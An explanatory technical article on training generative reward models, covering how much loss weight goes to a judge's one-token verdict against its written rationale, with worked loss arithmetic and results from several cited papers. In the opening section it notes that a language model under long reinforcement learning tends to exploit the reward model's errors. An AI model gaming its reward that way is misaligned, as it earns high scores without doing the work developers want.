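# Training generative reward models: how much weight to give the verdict and how much the reasoning

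## What a generative judge is and how it is trained

A reward model scores a language model's answers. Nobody can write a program that checks whether an explanation is helpful or an argument is sound, so developers train a model on examples of better and worse answers and use its scores in place of human judgment.

Developers use the reward model's scores in two ways. One is reinforcement learning, in which a language model answers a prompt, the reward model scores the answer, and an algorithm adjusts the language model's weights to make high-scoring answers more likely. In the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert (2026) compares the reward model to the environment in classical reinforcement learning, except that the reward model has to be learned from data and remains a proxy for what developers want. During long training, the language model tends to exploit the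 proxy's errors.

The other use, best-of-N selection, does not change the language model. A developer samples N answers to the same question, scores each one and keeps the answer with the highest score. Suppose a model solves a hard problem once in eight attempts on average. Eight samples will include at least one right answer about two times in three, and the gain depends on whether the reward model ranks a right answer first.

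### A number or a written judgment

To build a discriminative reward model, a developer adds a small linear layer to an ordinary language model. The layer turns the model's internal state at the last token into a single number (a token is a word or piece of a word, the unit of text a language model reads and writes). That number is the score, and it comes without an explanation. In their survey *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning*, Pan, Liang and Lin (2026) list this opacity among the design's weaknesses. They also object that the design makes little use of the underlying model's ability to generate text, which it learned in pre-training.

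A generative judge keeps the text output. It reads the question and the answer and writes an assessment that ends in a short verdict, such as "Yes" or "No", "A" or "B", or a score. The token that states the decision is called the verdict token, and the reasoning, which normally comes before it, is called the rationale. In *Generative Verifiers*, Zhang, Hosseini and colleagues (2024) trained such judges to answer the question "Is the answer correct (Yes/No)?" and used the probability of "Yes" as the score. Generative judges are also called generative reward models, generative verifiers or LLM-as-a-judge, though the last term often means an off-the-shelf model with a prompt and no special training.

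Without a rationale, a generative judge is much like a classifier. A language model computes a raw score, or logit, for every token in its vocabulary and converts the logits into probabilities. If nearly all the probability falls on "Yes" and "No", the probability of "Yes" depends almost entirely on the difference between those two logits, as it would in a classifier with those two words as its labels. The main difference between the designs comes from the rationale, which lets the judge reason in text before it gives a verdict.

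### One example in three formats

The arithmetic problem below follows one that Zhang and colleagues print, with the wording changed and a tidier rationale. In its full form, a training example for a judge looks like this:

> Question: Carol takes 4 hours to write a song and half as long to record it. Editing takes another 90 minutes. What percentage of her working time went on editing?
>
> Candidate answer: Recording took 2 hours, so the total is 4 + 2 + 1.5 = 7.5 hours. Editing took 90 / 7.5 = 12% of the time. The answer is 12.
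>
> Rationale: Half of 4 hours is 2 hours, so the recording time is right. Ninety minutes is 1.5 hours, so the total of 7.5 hours is right as well. The last step divides minutes by hours. With both figures in hours the share is 1.5 / 7.5 = 20%, not 12%.
>
> Is the answer correct (Yes/No)?
>
> Verdict: No

The judge reads the question and the candidate answer. The rationale and the verdict are the target, the text that it has to learn to produce. The same example with the verdict alone has a target of one token:

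> Question: Carol takes 4 hours to write a song and half as long to record it. Editing takes another 90 minutes. What percentage of her working time went on editing?
>
> Candidate answer: Recording took 2 hours, so the total is 4 + 2 + 1.5 = 7.5 hours. Editing took 90 / 7.5 = 12% of the time. The answer is 12.
>
> Is the answer correct (Yes/No)?
>
> Verdict: No

Both of these are pointwise, meaning the judge looks at one answer at a time. In pairwise judging, it sees two answers and picks the better one. *From Generation to Judgment* (Li, Jiang and colleagues, 2024), a survey of language models as judges, makes the same distinction and adds a listwise format for three or more candidates. Here is a pairwise version of Carol's problem.

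> Question: Carol takes 4 hours to write a song and half as long to record it. Editing takes another 90 minutes. What percentage of her working time went on editing?
>
> Answer A: The total is 7.5 hours. Editing took 90 / 7.5 = 12% of the time.
>
> Answer B: The total is 7.5 hours. Editing took 1.5 / 7.5 = 20% of the time.
>
> Rationale: Both answers find the right total. Answer A then divides minutes by hours, while Answer B converts the editing time first and gets the correct share.
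>
> Verdict: B

Pointwise judging suits questions with a checkable answer. For other questions, pairwise judging works better, since people find it easier to say which of two poems they prefer than to call one poem correct. Lambert reproduces a well-known pairwise prompt that asks for a short explanation and then a letter, with "C" for a tie. The pairwise format doesn't give a score for a single answer, so a developer who wants the best of sixteen candidates has to run a series of comparisons.

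### The loss functions

Training changes a model's weights so as to lower a loss, a number that measures its error on the training data. For a single token the usual loss is cross-entropy, the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the token actually standing at that place in the target:

$$\ell_t = -\log p_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

Here $x$ is the input, $y_t$ the target token at position $t$, $y_{<t}$ the target tokens before it, and $\theta$ the model's weights. If the right verdict is "No" and the judge gives it a probability of 0.8, the loss is −ln 0.8, or about 0.22. At a probability of 0.1, the loss is about 2.30. The loss is zero only when the judge gives the right verdict a probability of 1.

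Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) applies this loss to every token of a target text and adds up the results:

$$L_{\text{SFT}} = -\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log p_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

If a model gives the three tokens of a target text probabilities of 0.5, 0.9 and 0.8, the losses are 0.69, 0.11 and 0.22, which sum to 1.02. This sum is the negative logarithm of 0.36, the product of the three probabilities, so lowering the SFT loss is the same as raising the probability of the whole text. Many implementations divide the sum by the number of tokens, which gives 0.34 here. They also leave the prompt out of the sum, as Lambert explains, so that the judge learns to write judgments rather than to predict the questions.

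During this training, the judge predicts each token from the correct preceding text. It therefore predicts the verdict from the whole target rationale, which in Carol's case includes the words "20%, not 12%". In use, it has only the rationale it has just written, including any mistakes.

Discriminative reward models can train on single answers with a yes-or-no version of cross-entropy, but for preference data the standard choice is the Bradley–Terry loss. It comes from a statistical model of paired comparisons that dates from 1952, in which the probability that a person prefers one item to another depends only on the difference between their scores. With $s_\theta$ for the score, $y_c$ for the answer that the person chose and $y_r$ for the one they rejected, the loss is

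$$L_{\text{BT}} = -\log \sigma\big(s_\theta(x, y_c) - s_\theta(x, y_r)\big), \qquad \sigma(u) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-u}}$$

If the chosen answer scores 2.0 and the rejected one 0.5, the difference is 1.5, the model's probability for the human choice is 0.82, and the loss is 0.20. If the scores were swapped, the loss would be 1.70. Adding ten points to both scores changes neither the probability nor the loss, so a Bradley–Terry score is meaningful only relative to the scores of other answers to the same question.

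Reinforcement learning is another way to train a generative judge. The judge writes its own rationale and verdict and earns a reward when the verdict matches the label, so the data need no target rationales. Li and colleagues name SFT as the most widely used method for training judges, while the Qwen-Character Team (2026), in *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback*, already calls reinforcement learning on preference labels the mainstream approach. The difference may reflect how fast practice has changed. The reinforcement learning reward has its own imbalance, because it depends only on the verdict, and a judge choosing between two options can earn it by guessing correctly.

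### Where labels and rationales come from

A label records which verdict is right. When questions have known answers, a program can produce thousands of labels. Zhang and colleagues took about 7,200 training problems from GSM8K, a collection of grade-school word problems, had a language model write 50 solutions to each, and compared the final answers with the known ones. They kept at most 16 correct and 16 incorrect solutions per problem, which allows up to about 230,000 labelled examples. Such labels are imperfect because the program sometimes rejects a right answer in an unusual form, and a solution can reach the right answer through bad reasoning.

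Where no answer key exists, labels come from people who choose between two answers, and public collections of these choices contain tens of thousands of pairs. Developers can also create comparisons themselves. *Making Evaluation Explicit Is Not Enough* (2026) combines preference data on chat, safety and mathematics with a collection made by planting bugs in working programs, so that the intact version is the better answer by construction. The collection's makers remove comments that would reveal the bug.

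Rationales are harder to collect than labels. To write one, a person has to read both answers closely, find what matters and put it into words, while labeling takes only a click. *EnGRICH* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) used 12,000 comparisons with a written human critique and 48,000 with only a label. The gap is wider in *GRAM-R²* (Wang, Mu and colleagues, 2025), which used about 40,500 examples with rationales and a million without. Researchers assembled these mixtures for their own experiments, so the proportions don't represent all existing data, but both teams designed their methods around the shortage.

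For a few artificial tasks, a program can write the rationale. If the task is to string together the last letters of several words, the program can check each word in turn and state whether its letter is right. For other tasks, developers use language models to write the rationales. *Making Evaluation Explicit Is Not Enough* had a large open model, Qwen3.5-397B-A17B, write an evaluation of every labelled pair, and discarded the evaluations whose verdict contradicted the label. The writer need not be a stronger model. Zhang and colleagues used one model, Gemini 1.0 Pro, both to solve the GSM8K problems and to write rationales about the solutions. To make writing the rationales easier, they showed the model another solution that had reached the right answer. They did not show this extra solution to the judge during training, because the judge would not have one in use. A judge can also write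 its own training rationales, which are again filtered using the labels.

Zhang and colleagues point out that when there are only two possible verdicts, a rationale that guesses at random passes a label filter half the time. A rationale can also contain false statements and still end in the correct verdict. In their printed output for Carol's problem, the trained judge marks the step that adds up to 7.5 hours as incorrect, then arrives at 7.5 hours itself, and ends with the correct verdict, "No". Training on that text would teach a false criticism along with a correct label.

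### One token against hundreds

A judge that trains on rationales therefore learns from two kinds of text at once. With $z$ for the rationale and $v$ for the verdict, the SFT loss on one example splits into two parts:

$$L_{\text{SFT}} = -\sum_{t=1}^{n} \log p_\theta(z_t \mid x, z_{<t}) \; - \; \log p_\theta(v \mid x, z)$$

The sum covers the $n$ tokens of the rationale, often several hundred. The label, carefully produced by people or programs, directly affects the single term at the end.

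Suppose the rationale has 200 tokens and the judge gives each a probability of 0.70. The rationale then contributes 71.3 to the loss. If the judge gives the two possible verdicts equal probability, 0.5 each, the verdict contributes 0.69, just under one per cent of the total. Raising the probability of every rationale token from 0.70 to 0.71 lowers the loss by 2.8, while raising the probability of the correct verdict from 0.5 to 1 lowers it by only 0.69. A judge can therefore reduce its training loss considerably by learning its teacher's phrasing, while its verdicts stay no better than chance.

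Target formats with more structure make the verdict's share even smaller. *A Dual-Hypothesis Reasoning Framework for LLM Guardrails* (2026) is about models that classify text as safe or unsafe. Its example target contains an argument that the text is safe, an argument that it is unsafe, a deliberation between them, a one-word winner, and a final record in a fixed data format. Standard SFT gives each bracket and comma in that record the same weight as the word "unsafe".

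The rationale doesn't necessarily count for too much, because part of it is the judgment. In Carol's example, the sentence about dividing minutes by hours determines the verdict, and a judge that has learned to write that sentence in the right place is unlikely to get the last token wrong. But SFT treats that sentence like any other. *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning via Selective Critical Token Fine-Tuning* (2025) describes this problem for reasoning text in general, where the loss weights all tokens equally although only a small fraction of them determine whether the result is correct. It identifies these tokens by replacing each with another and checking whether the final answer becomes wrong.

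With the weighted training objective, whoever trains the judge explicitly chooses how much the verdict and the rationale each count. In plain SFT, their relative weight depends on the length of the rationale. When the loss is averaged over tokens, a one-token verdict has a weight of 1/51 after 50 tokens of reasoning and 1/501 after 500.

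## The weighted training objective, with maximum likelihood as one setting

The split of the SFT loss into a rationale part and a verdict part follows from the chain rule of probability. The probability of a rationale $z$ and a verdict $v$ together is the probability of the rationale times that of the verdict given the rationale, or in logarithms:

$$\log p_\theta(z, v \mid x) = \log p_\theta(z \mid x) + \log p_\theta(v \mid x, z)$$

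With the signs reversed, the two terms on the right are the rationale loss $L_R$ and the verdict loss $L_V$. The weighted objective puts a number of the developer's choosing in front of each:

$$L = w_R L_R + w_V L_V$$

The balance depends only on the ratio of the two weights. Doubling both doubles the loss, which in plain gradient descent has the same effect as doubling the learning rate.

### Maximum likelihood and the two extremes

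With both weights at 1, $L$ is the negative logarithm of the joint likelihood, and minimising it is maximum likelihood training on the whole text. *Generative Reward Models* (Mahan, Phung and colleagues, 2024) splits the loss of a pairwise judge into a verdict term and a rationale term, with no coefficient on either. Zhang and colleagues minimised the same quantity without splitting it. *MR3* (Anugraha, Hung and colleagues, 2025) trains judges that score answers in 72 languages. They generate a reasoning trace, a short explanation and a score, and the loss sums over the tokens of all three. In each case, the equal weights followed from using SFT.

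The joint likelihood covers only the rationale in the training data. A judge could reach the same verdict through many other rationales, and maximizing the marginal likelihood, which sums over all possible rationales, requires a different kind of training.

Setting $w_R$ to 0 trains only the verdict, with the rationale kept in the judge's context. *Rethinking Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2025) uses this setting for the second of two training stages, in models that answer questions rather than judge answers. The first stage is ordinary SFT on both the reasoning and the answer, and the second computes the loss on the answer tokens alone. The first stage is necessary because the second doesn't teach the model to write reasoning. A judge trained only with the second stage would learn to take the verdict from rationales it didn't write, which most language models can already do.

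Mahan and colleagues also train a judge on the verdict with no rationale in either the target or the context. This judge has to decide from the question and the answers, while a judge given a rationale in its context mostly has to read the conclusion off it. People describe both methods as training on the verdict alone, although the tasks are different.

At the opposite extreme, with $w_V$ at 0, the judge is trained only to imitate the reasoning. Its verdicts then depend on how well the model could already draw a verdict from a rationale before this training. This may be good enough when every rationale states its conclusion plainly. But many developers use the probability of "Yes" as the score, and this setting doesn't train that probability directly.

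### Averages in place of sums

The weights $w_R$ and $w_V$ multiply sums, so anyone who wants an even balance has to know how long the rationales are. The component-normalised loss avoids this by averaging within each part before mixing. Let $T$ be the number of rationale tokens (in the SFT formula of the previous section it was the length of the whole target) and $V$ the number of verdict tokens:

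$$L_\lambda = \lambda \, \frac{L_R}{T} + (1-\lambda) \, \frac{L_V}{V}$$

Hu, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Better Legal Reasoning LLMs*, use this formula to train models on legal cases, where the reasoning is often several times as long as the answer. A smaller $\lambda$ puts more emphasis on the answer. Ghita and Desai (2026), in *Effective Teacher Support for Reasoning Distillation*, use the same formula but put $\lambda$ on the answer, so a large value in one paper corresponds to a small value in the other. Ghita and Desai use 0.5, which gives the same weights under either convention. From here on, $\lambda$ is always the weight of the reasoning.

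Other papers write this family of objectives differently. *Balanced Thinking* (Perek, Wiesel and colleagues, 2026), which trains models to answer questions about images, puts separate weights on the two averages. *A Survey of Process Reward Models* (Zheng, Zhu and colleagues, 2025), which covers judges that assess a solution step by step, suggests adding the full rationale loss to $\lambda$ times a yes-or-no cross-entropy on the score.

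| Source | Rationale term | Verdict or answer term |
|---|---|---|
| Mahan and colleagues | 1 × sum | 1 × sum |
| Zheng and colleagues | 1 × sum | λ × yes-or-no cross-entropy |
| Hu and colleagues | λ × mean | (1 − λ) × mean |
| Ghita and Desai | (1 − λ) × mean | λ × mean |
| Perek and colleagues | own weight × mean | own weight × mean |

*A Dual-Hypothesis Reasoning Framework for LLM Guardrails* uses an objective with more parts. It averages the loss separately over the reasoning, the one-word winner, the safety label, the explanation and the formatting, and adds a term that pulls the model's internal representation of the deliberation towards the argument for the correct label. Its authors chose the weights by intuition and attribute most of the benefit to the separate averaging.

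With averaging, it matters where the rationale ends. Ghita and Desai count the tag that closes the reasoning as part of the reasoning. Perek and colleagues count it as part of the answer, to encourage the model to stop reasoning and answer. When the verdict is a single token, such choices can change its effective weight a lot. If the verdict part consists of the word "Verdict", a colon, "No" and an end marker, then $V$ is 4, and three quarters of the weight goes to three tokens that the judge soon predicts with near certainty. Using a separate component for formatting, as the guardrail framework does, solves this.

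When an example has only a verdict or only a rationale, Ghita and Desai give that part the full weight. In a mixed data set with $\lambda$ at 0.5, a verdict without a rationale would then count twice as much as a verdict with one, whereas in summed SFT they count the same. A developer whose data are mostly bare labels should decide whether they want those labels to count for more.

### Ordinary fine-tuning as a value of λ

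Token-averaged SFT divides the summed loss by the total number of tokens. Multiplying and dividing each part by its own length gives

$$\frac{L_R + L_V}{T+V} = \frac{T}{T+V}\cdot\frac{L_R}{T} + \frac{V}{T+V}\cdot\frac{L_V}{V}$$

For a single example, ordinary SFT is the component-normalised loss with $\lambda = T/(T+V)$. This follows algebraically from the two definitions. A 300-token rationale with a one-token verdict gives $\lambda = 300/301$, or about 0.997. Perek and colleagues mention a data set in which the reasoning is on average 150 times as long as the answer, and that ratio gives about 0.993.

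In real data the lengths vary. *Process Reward Models That Think* (2025) describes a training set of 1,000 verification texts with an average length of 1,037 tokens, the shortest 207 and the longest 3,669. These texts give a verdict on every step of a solution. If each instead ended in a single verdict token, the implied $\lambda$ would range from 0.9952 for the shortest text to 0.9997 for the longest, and the verdict's weight, $1-\lambda$, would be about 18 times as large in the shortest as in the longest. No single $\lambda$ therefore reproduces SFT on such data. Perek and colleagues note that their own loss also differs from SFT, even when its weights stay fixed, because it does not depend on length.

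It often helps to translate $\lambda$ into a per-token multiplier $m$, the weight of one verdict token relative to one rationale token:

$$m = \frac{(1-\lambda)\,T}{\lambda\,V}, \qquad \lambda = \frac{T}{T+mV}$$

SFT has $m = 1$ at every length. With $\lambda$ at 0.5 and one verdict token, $m$ equals the length of the rationale, so it would range from 207 to 3,669 across the verification texts. If $m$ is fixed instead, the verdict's overall weight shrinks as the rationale grows. The coefficient in Zheng and colleagues' formula works like $m$, so it would have to be about 300 to give the verdict and a 300-token rationale equal weight.

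*Open-MOPD* (Gao, Chi and colleagues, 2026) deals with the same arithmetic when training one model on mathematics, coding and instruction following, with a specialist teacher model for each that scores every token the student writes. Instruction-following prompts made up 20.3% of the prompts but, because the responses are short, only 0.99% of the tokens that contributed to the gradient. A domain can be restored to a target share by weighting its tokens by the target share divided by the current share. To match the prompt shares, the weight is 20.3/0.99, or about 20.5, for instruction following and about 0.80 for everything else. For a judge with 300 rationale tokens and one verdict token, an even split gives the verdict token a weight of 150.5 and each rationale token about 0.50, again a ratio of 300.

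### A 300-token example

Suppose each of the 300 rationale tokens has a loss of 0.5 nats (units of natural-log loss), which corresponds to a probability of 0.61. The verdict token has a loss of 0.69 nats, which corresponds to a probability of 0.5, the same as chance. In the summed loss, the rationale contributes 150 nats and the verdict contributes 0.69, so the verdict makes up about 0.5% of the total. With the rationale loss averaged over its tokens and $\lambda = 0.5$, the rationale contributes 0.25 and the verdict 0.345, so the verdict makes up 58% of the total.

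| λ | Weight of the verdict token relative to one rationale token | Verdict's share of the loss |
|---|---|---|
| 0.997 (maximum likelihood) | 1 | 0.5% |
| 0.99 | 3 | 1.4% |
| 0.9 | 33 | 13% |
| 0.5 | 300 | 58% |
| 0.1 | 2,700 | 93% |

A $\lambda$ of 0.9 puts most of the loss on the reasoning, but it still counts the verdict 33 times as heavily as SFT would. The settings 0.1, 0.3, 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9 are all far from maximum likelihood. Multiplying the verdict's SFT weight by 1, 3, 10, 30, 100 and 300 covers the range more evenly.

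Loss values are not comparable across settings. In the example, the same judge on the same text has an average loss of 0.50 under SFT and 0.60 at $\lambda = 0.5$. *Do Pretraining Optimizer Gains Transfer to KL Distillation?* (2026) trains on the evenly split loss but reports validation results as a plain average over tokens, in which the longer reasoning generally dominates. This makes its runs comparable, but for a judge, such an average would barely reflect any improvement in the verdicts. It makes more sense to log the average reasoning loss and the average verdict loss separately.

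In real rationales, the loss also varies from token to token instead of staying at 0.5 nats. *On the Role of Reasoning Patterns in the Generalization Discrepancy* (2026) found a long tail of high token losses in reasoning text. Most of the frequent tokens in the tail mark a change of direction in the argument. After training, these tokens still had an average loss of 1.5 nats in one data set and 1.8 in another, far above the overall average, while routine steps such as simple sums had very little loss. A rationale with 240 tokens at 0.2 nats and 60 at 1.7 also totals 150 nats, but most of its training signal comes from a fifth of the tokens. Changing $\lambda$ does not change how the signal is spread within the rationale.

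### Share of the loss and share of the gradient

Training follows the gradient of the loss, which is the direction and rate at which the loss changes as the model's weights change. A component can make up a large part of the loss but contribute little to the gradient. *Rethinking Token Reweighting for SFT* (Li, He and colleagues, 2026) explains that the gradient with respect to each token's logit is the token's predicted probability minus its target, which is 1 for the token in the data and 0 for every other token. Training therefore raises the logit of a correct rationale token with a gradient of size 0.39 if its probability is 0.61, and that of a correct verdict token with a gradient of size 0.5 if its probability is 0.5.

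In the 300-token example, the verdict accounts for 0.4% of the summed pushes and 0.5% of the loss. The two shares differ more when the judge is confidently wrong. If the probability of the correct verdict drops from 0.5 to 0.01, the verdict loss rises almost sevenfold, from 0.69 to 4.61, while the push only roughly doubles, from 0.5 to 0.99.

The verdict's share of the loss also changes as the judge learns. If the rationale makes the verdict obvious, the judge may soon predict it with a probability of 0.99, which leaves a loss of 0.01. Even at $\lambda = 0.5$, the verdict then makes up only 2% of the total, because the weight multiplies the remaining error. Gao and colleagues saw a similar shift between their domains. Although the token budgets were equal at the start, the balance changed within tens of steps because the student caught up with some teachers faster than with others.

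Part of the rationale loss never goes away. If a teacher model opens its rationales in ten equally common ways, the best possible judge gives each opening a probability of 0.1, and its loss on the first token stays at 2.3 nats however long it trains. Once the judge has learned the ten openings, the gradients from different examples cancel out on average and contribute only noise. A judge that trains on its own rationales starts close to this state. This fits the guardrail framework's argument for a low weight on reasoning, which is that light supervision is enough because the base model wrote the rationales and can already produce such text.

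When the pushes on the logits are propagated back to the network's weights, the contributions of different tokens can reinforce or cancel one another. Three hundred gradients of equal length that point in unrelated directions add up to a vector only about 17 times as long as one of them (the square root of 300). If the rationale's gradients were like that, the verdict would have far more influence under SFT than its half a per cent suggests, whereas if they all pointed the same way, its influence would be about as small as the table implies. Computing the gradients of the two parts separately on the same batch and comparing their lengths and directions would show how much influence each has.

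Li, He and colleagues show that a non-negative weight scales the direct update for a token but never reverses it. If a rationale contains a false criticism, as some of the machine-written ones do, any positive $\lambda$ raises the probability of that criticism, and a smaller $\lambda$ only raises it more slowly.

### When the weights make a difference

With unlimited data and an unlimited model, training a judge with 300 times the weight on its verdict would not make its verdicts better. This follows from textbook facts about cross-entropy and is not a finding of the papers above.

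Let $q$ be the distribution from which the training data come. The expected cross-entropy equals the entropy of the data, which no model can change, plus the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the data and the model. The KL divergence measures how far apart two distributions are. It is never negative, and it is zero only when they are identical. Applied to both parts of the loss, this gives

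$$\mathbb{E}[L] = w_R \, \mathbb{E}_x\big[\mathrm{KL}\big(q(z \mid x) \,\|\, p_\theta(z \mid x)\big)\big] + w_V \, \mathbb{E}_{x,z}\big[\mathrm{KL}\big(q(v \mid x, z) \,\|\, p_\theta(v \mid x, z)\big)\big] + \text{constant}$$

A model of unlimited capacity can match both the rationales and the verdicts, which brings both divergences to zero, so the best model is the same whether $w_V$ is 1 or 300.

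The argument fails when $w_R = 0$. The second expectation is over rationales from the training data. When $w_R$ is positive, the ideal judge writes rationales with the same distribution, so its verdict training applies to the rationales it will write in use. When $w_R = 0$, no term in the loss trains the judge's rationales, so they may be quite different from the ones its verdicts were trained on.

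So the weights matter when the ideal conditions fail, for example when the rationale and the verdict share parameters. Suppose they share a single parameter $\theta$, and the rationale loss is $(\theta-1)^2$ and the verdict loss is $(\theta+1)^2$. Equal weights give $\theta = 0$, and a verdict weight three times as large gives $\theta = -0.5$. If each loss had its own parameter, both losses would reach zero at any positive weights. A language model with billions of parameters is closer to the second case, but many developers train only a small set of added parameters, as the guardrail framework does, and then lowering one loss may well raise the other. Sharing can also help. The judge uses the same parameters to write the sentence about minutes and hours and to predict "No" after it, so learning one may make it better at the other.

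A judge trained on finite data can memorise both the verdicts and the rationales. A balanced yes-or-no label carries at most 0.69 nats of information. A large verdict weight pushes the judge to fit every label, including the wrong ones, while a large rationale weight pushes it to reproduce the teacher's wording. Developers usually stop training before the judge has fully memorised either part, and the weights affect which part it has memorised more by then.

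Even without memorisation, stopping early matters because a low-weight component may not have been learned yet when training ends. Li, He and colleagues make the general point that token weights change the course of training rather than rescale its result. Perek and colleagues use this by changing the weights during training, which would serve no purpose under the ideal conditions. They lower the weight on reasoning from 1.0 to 0.5 along a cosine curve and keep the weight on the answer at 1.0, so $\lambda$ falls from 0.50 to 0.33.

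The best $\lambda$ therefore has to be found by experiment. It can depend on the size of the data set, the number of trainable parameters and the length of the run, so a value that works in one paper may not work in another.

### Dividing by length favours short rationales

The argument above assumed that the weights are the same for every rationale. The component-normalised loss breaks this assumption because it divides by $T$, which depends on the rationale. *VCORE* (2025), which is about training on reasoning text in general, writes the standard loss in a similar form, dividing each text's log-probability by its length. None of the papers here states how this division affects the ideal judge, so the effect is again derived.

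Minimising the expected value of $-\log p_\theta(z \mid x)/T(z)$ over all distributions gives

$$p^*(z \mid x) \propto \frac{q(z \mid x)}{T(z)}$$

The ideal judge now writes each rationale with a frequency proportional to its frequency in the data divided by its length, instead of reproducing the data. If half the training rationales for a question are 100 tokens long and the other half are 300, the judge will write a short one 75% of the time. The shift happens where the short and long texts diverge, because the token that starts the short rationale has a weight of 1/100 in the loss, while the token that starts the long one has a weight of only 1/300.

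Shorter rationales take less compute to generate, which a developer may welcome, but favouring them can skew the verdicts if length is correlated with the verdict. Explaining an error takes more words than approving a correct solution. Suppose that, for a disputed answer, half the rationales are 100 tokens long and end in "Yes", while the other half are 300 tokens long and end in "No". The judge predicts the right verdict after each rationale, but it writes the approving one three times out of four, so 75% of its verdicts are "Yes", compared with 50% in the data. If every question has a certain label and a filter keeps only the rationales that agree with it, an ideal judge would shorten its reasoning without changing its verdicts. A real judge is often unsure which kind of case it is judging, and the same bias towards shorter text could then affect its verdicts. It is not yet known how large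 this effect is in practice.

Ghita and Desai's objective avoids the problem when it uses the teacher's full probabilities, because the student then learns from the teacher's whole distribution at each position instead of only the token that came next. That distribution is the same whether the text turns out short or long, so the length changes how strongly the student learns from a position but not what it learns there.

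For ordinary SFT data, dividing every rationale loss by the same constant, such as the average rationale length in the data set, removes the bias. All rationale tokens then have equal weight, and the ideal judge matches the data again. Dividing by the number of tokens in a large batch has nearly the same effect, but with a batch of one example the bias returns. With a constant divisor, however, $\lambda$ no longer fixes the balance between rationale and verdict within each example. If the divisor is 300 and $\lambda$ is 0.5, a 600-token rationale has twice the weight of its verdict, and a 150-token rationale has half the weight of its verdict.

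## Choosing whether to train on the verdict alone or on reasoning and verdict

Before setting any weights, a developer has to decide whether to include rationales in the judge's training target. Without them, the verdict is the whole target and there is nothing to balance. A fair comparison trains the same base model on the same labels, with and without rationales. Even then, the judge trained with rationales learns from more text, and in use it writes a few hundred tokens before each verdict, often repeating the process several times. Most of the results below don't separate the effect of the extra training text from that of the extra writing in use.

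### Problems with known answers

Zhang and colleagues compared the two approaches in August 2024. Their direct verifier learns to produce one token, "Yes" or "No", right after the candidate answer. Their chain-of-thought verifier learns to check the answer step by step before giving its verdict. In most of their tests, it writes 32 separate checks of the same answer, and its score is the average probability of "Yes" across them.

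The judges trained on two kinds of task. For string puzzles, such as putting words in alphabetical order, a program wrote flawless rationales. The judges trained on lists of two to four words and then had to check lists of five or six. For GSM8K, they trained on the filtered rationales that Gemini 1.0 Pro had written while seeing a reference solution. A second filter dropped a candidate solution unless more than half of its rationales agreed with the label, since widespread disagreement may mean that the label is wrong. The judges did much better when the writer of the rationales had a reference solution. Training on several rationales per candidate also helped, perhaps because the errors in individual rationales average out.

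The direct verifier, which gives no rationale, did as well as an ordinary classifier or slightly better. The chain-of-thought verifier did substantially better than both. On the string puzzles, it came close to a perfect verifier, which picks a right answer whenever the candidates include one. Best-of-N selection with the chain-of-thought verifier raised the share of problems solved from 5% to 45.3% on the string puzzles, from 73% to 93.4% on GSM8K, and from 28% to 44.6% on MATH, a set of competition problems far harder than those the verifier was trained on.

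Those gains are measured against a single attempt with no judge, so they overstate what the rationale adds. Zhang and colleagues also report the classifier's results on the mathematics questions in MMLU, a collection of multiple-choice exams. Both judges had trained only on grade-school problems.

| MMLU subject | One attempt, no judge | Best-of-N with classifier | Best-of-N with reasoning judge |
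|---|---|---|---|
| Elementary mathematics | 80.1% | 90.6% | 91.1% |
| High-school mathematics | 52.2% | 74.8% | 76.1% |
| College mathematics | 47.6% | 53.0% | 56.1% |
| Abstract algebra | 37.9% | 50.0% | 53.5% |

In abstract algebra, the classifier alone accounts for 12.1 of the 15.6 points, and reasoning adds the other 3.5. In elementary mathematics, reasoning adds half a point. Reasoning seems to help more as the questions get further from the training data, although they also get harder.

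The paper's loss function contains a λ that has nothing to do with the balance between rationale and verdict. With μ in its place, to keep the two apart, the loss is

$$L = L_{\text{SFT}}(D_{\text{verify}}) + \mu \, L_{\text{SFT}}(D_{\text{correct}})$$

The first data set contains judging examples, with or without rationales. The second contains problems with correct solutions, so μ sets how much the judge is also trained to solve problems. Zhang and colleagues set μ to 1/3 for the string puzzles and 1/4 for GSM8K. Training on solutions improved judges with and without rationales on every task, but too much of it made their judging worse. Within a judging example, every token has equal weight, as in any SFT, so μ does not change how much the rationale counts relative to the verdict.

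### Preference labels

Most preference data have no answer key. In October 2024, Mahan and colleagues used such data to compare verdict-only and reasoning judges, all starting from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. They trained one set of judges on UltraFeedback, about 61,000 pairs of answers to general requests, and another on UltraInteract, which covers mathematics, code and logic. They tested the judges in-distribution on held-out pairs from the same collection, and out-of-distribution on RewardBench, a benchmark with sections on chat, difficult chat, safety and reasoning.

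The verdict-only judge learned to name the better answer without writing anything first. The reasoning judges learned from rationales the model wrote itself. In the STaR-SFT variant, named after the 2022 Self-Taught Reasoner method, the model judged the training pairs, trained with ordinary SFT only on the rationales that led to the right verdict, and repeated the process.

STaR-DPO also uses the failures. It pairs a rationale and verdict that came out right, $(z^+, v^+)$, with a rationale and verdict on the same question that came out wrong, $(z^-, v^-)$, and applies direct preference optimisation (DPO), a loss for learning from such pairs:

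$$L_{\text{DPO}} = -\log \sigma\left(\beta \log \frac{p_\theta(z^+, v^+ \mid x)}{p_{\text{ref}}(z^+, v^+ \mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{p_\theta(z^-, v^- \mid x)}{p_{\text{ref}}(z^-, v^- \mid x)}\right)$$

Here $p_{\text{ref}}$ is a frozen reference copy of the judge, and β controls how strongly the loss responds to differences between the judge and this copy. The loss falls when the right text gains more probability, relative to the reference, than the wrong text does.

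After training on UltraFeedback, the judges had these accuracies. Those that reason took a majority vote over 32 rationales.

| Judge | UltraFeedback (in-distribution) | RewardBench (out-of-distribution) |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained, verdict only | 52.3% | 60.6% |
| Untrained, with reasoning | 67.8% | 75.2% or 77.8% |
| Trained on the verdict only | 73–74% | 78.9% |
| STaR-SFT | 67.4% | 77.1% |
| STaR-DPO | 73.9% | 81.9% |

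The paper gives two RewardBench figures for the untrained judge with reasoning, and the higher one leaves less room for improvement from training.

On familiar data, reasoning brought no advantage over training on the verdict alone. STaR-SFT, the closest of these methods to plain maximum likelihood on rationale and verdict, barely changed the judge's performance, probably because SFT mostly rewards the judge for reproducing text it could already write. In the DPO loss, an opening shared by the right and wrong rationales cancels exactly, and stock phrases found in both cancel roughly, so more of the signal comes from where they differ. Mahan and colleagues did not test this explanation.

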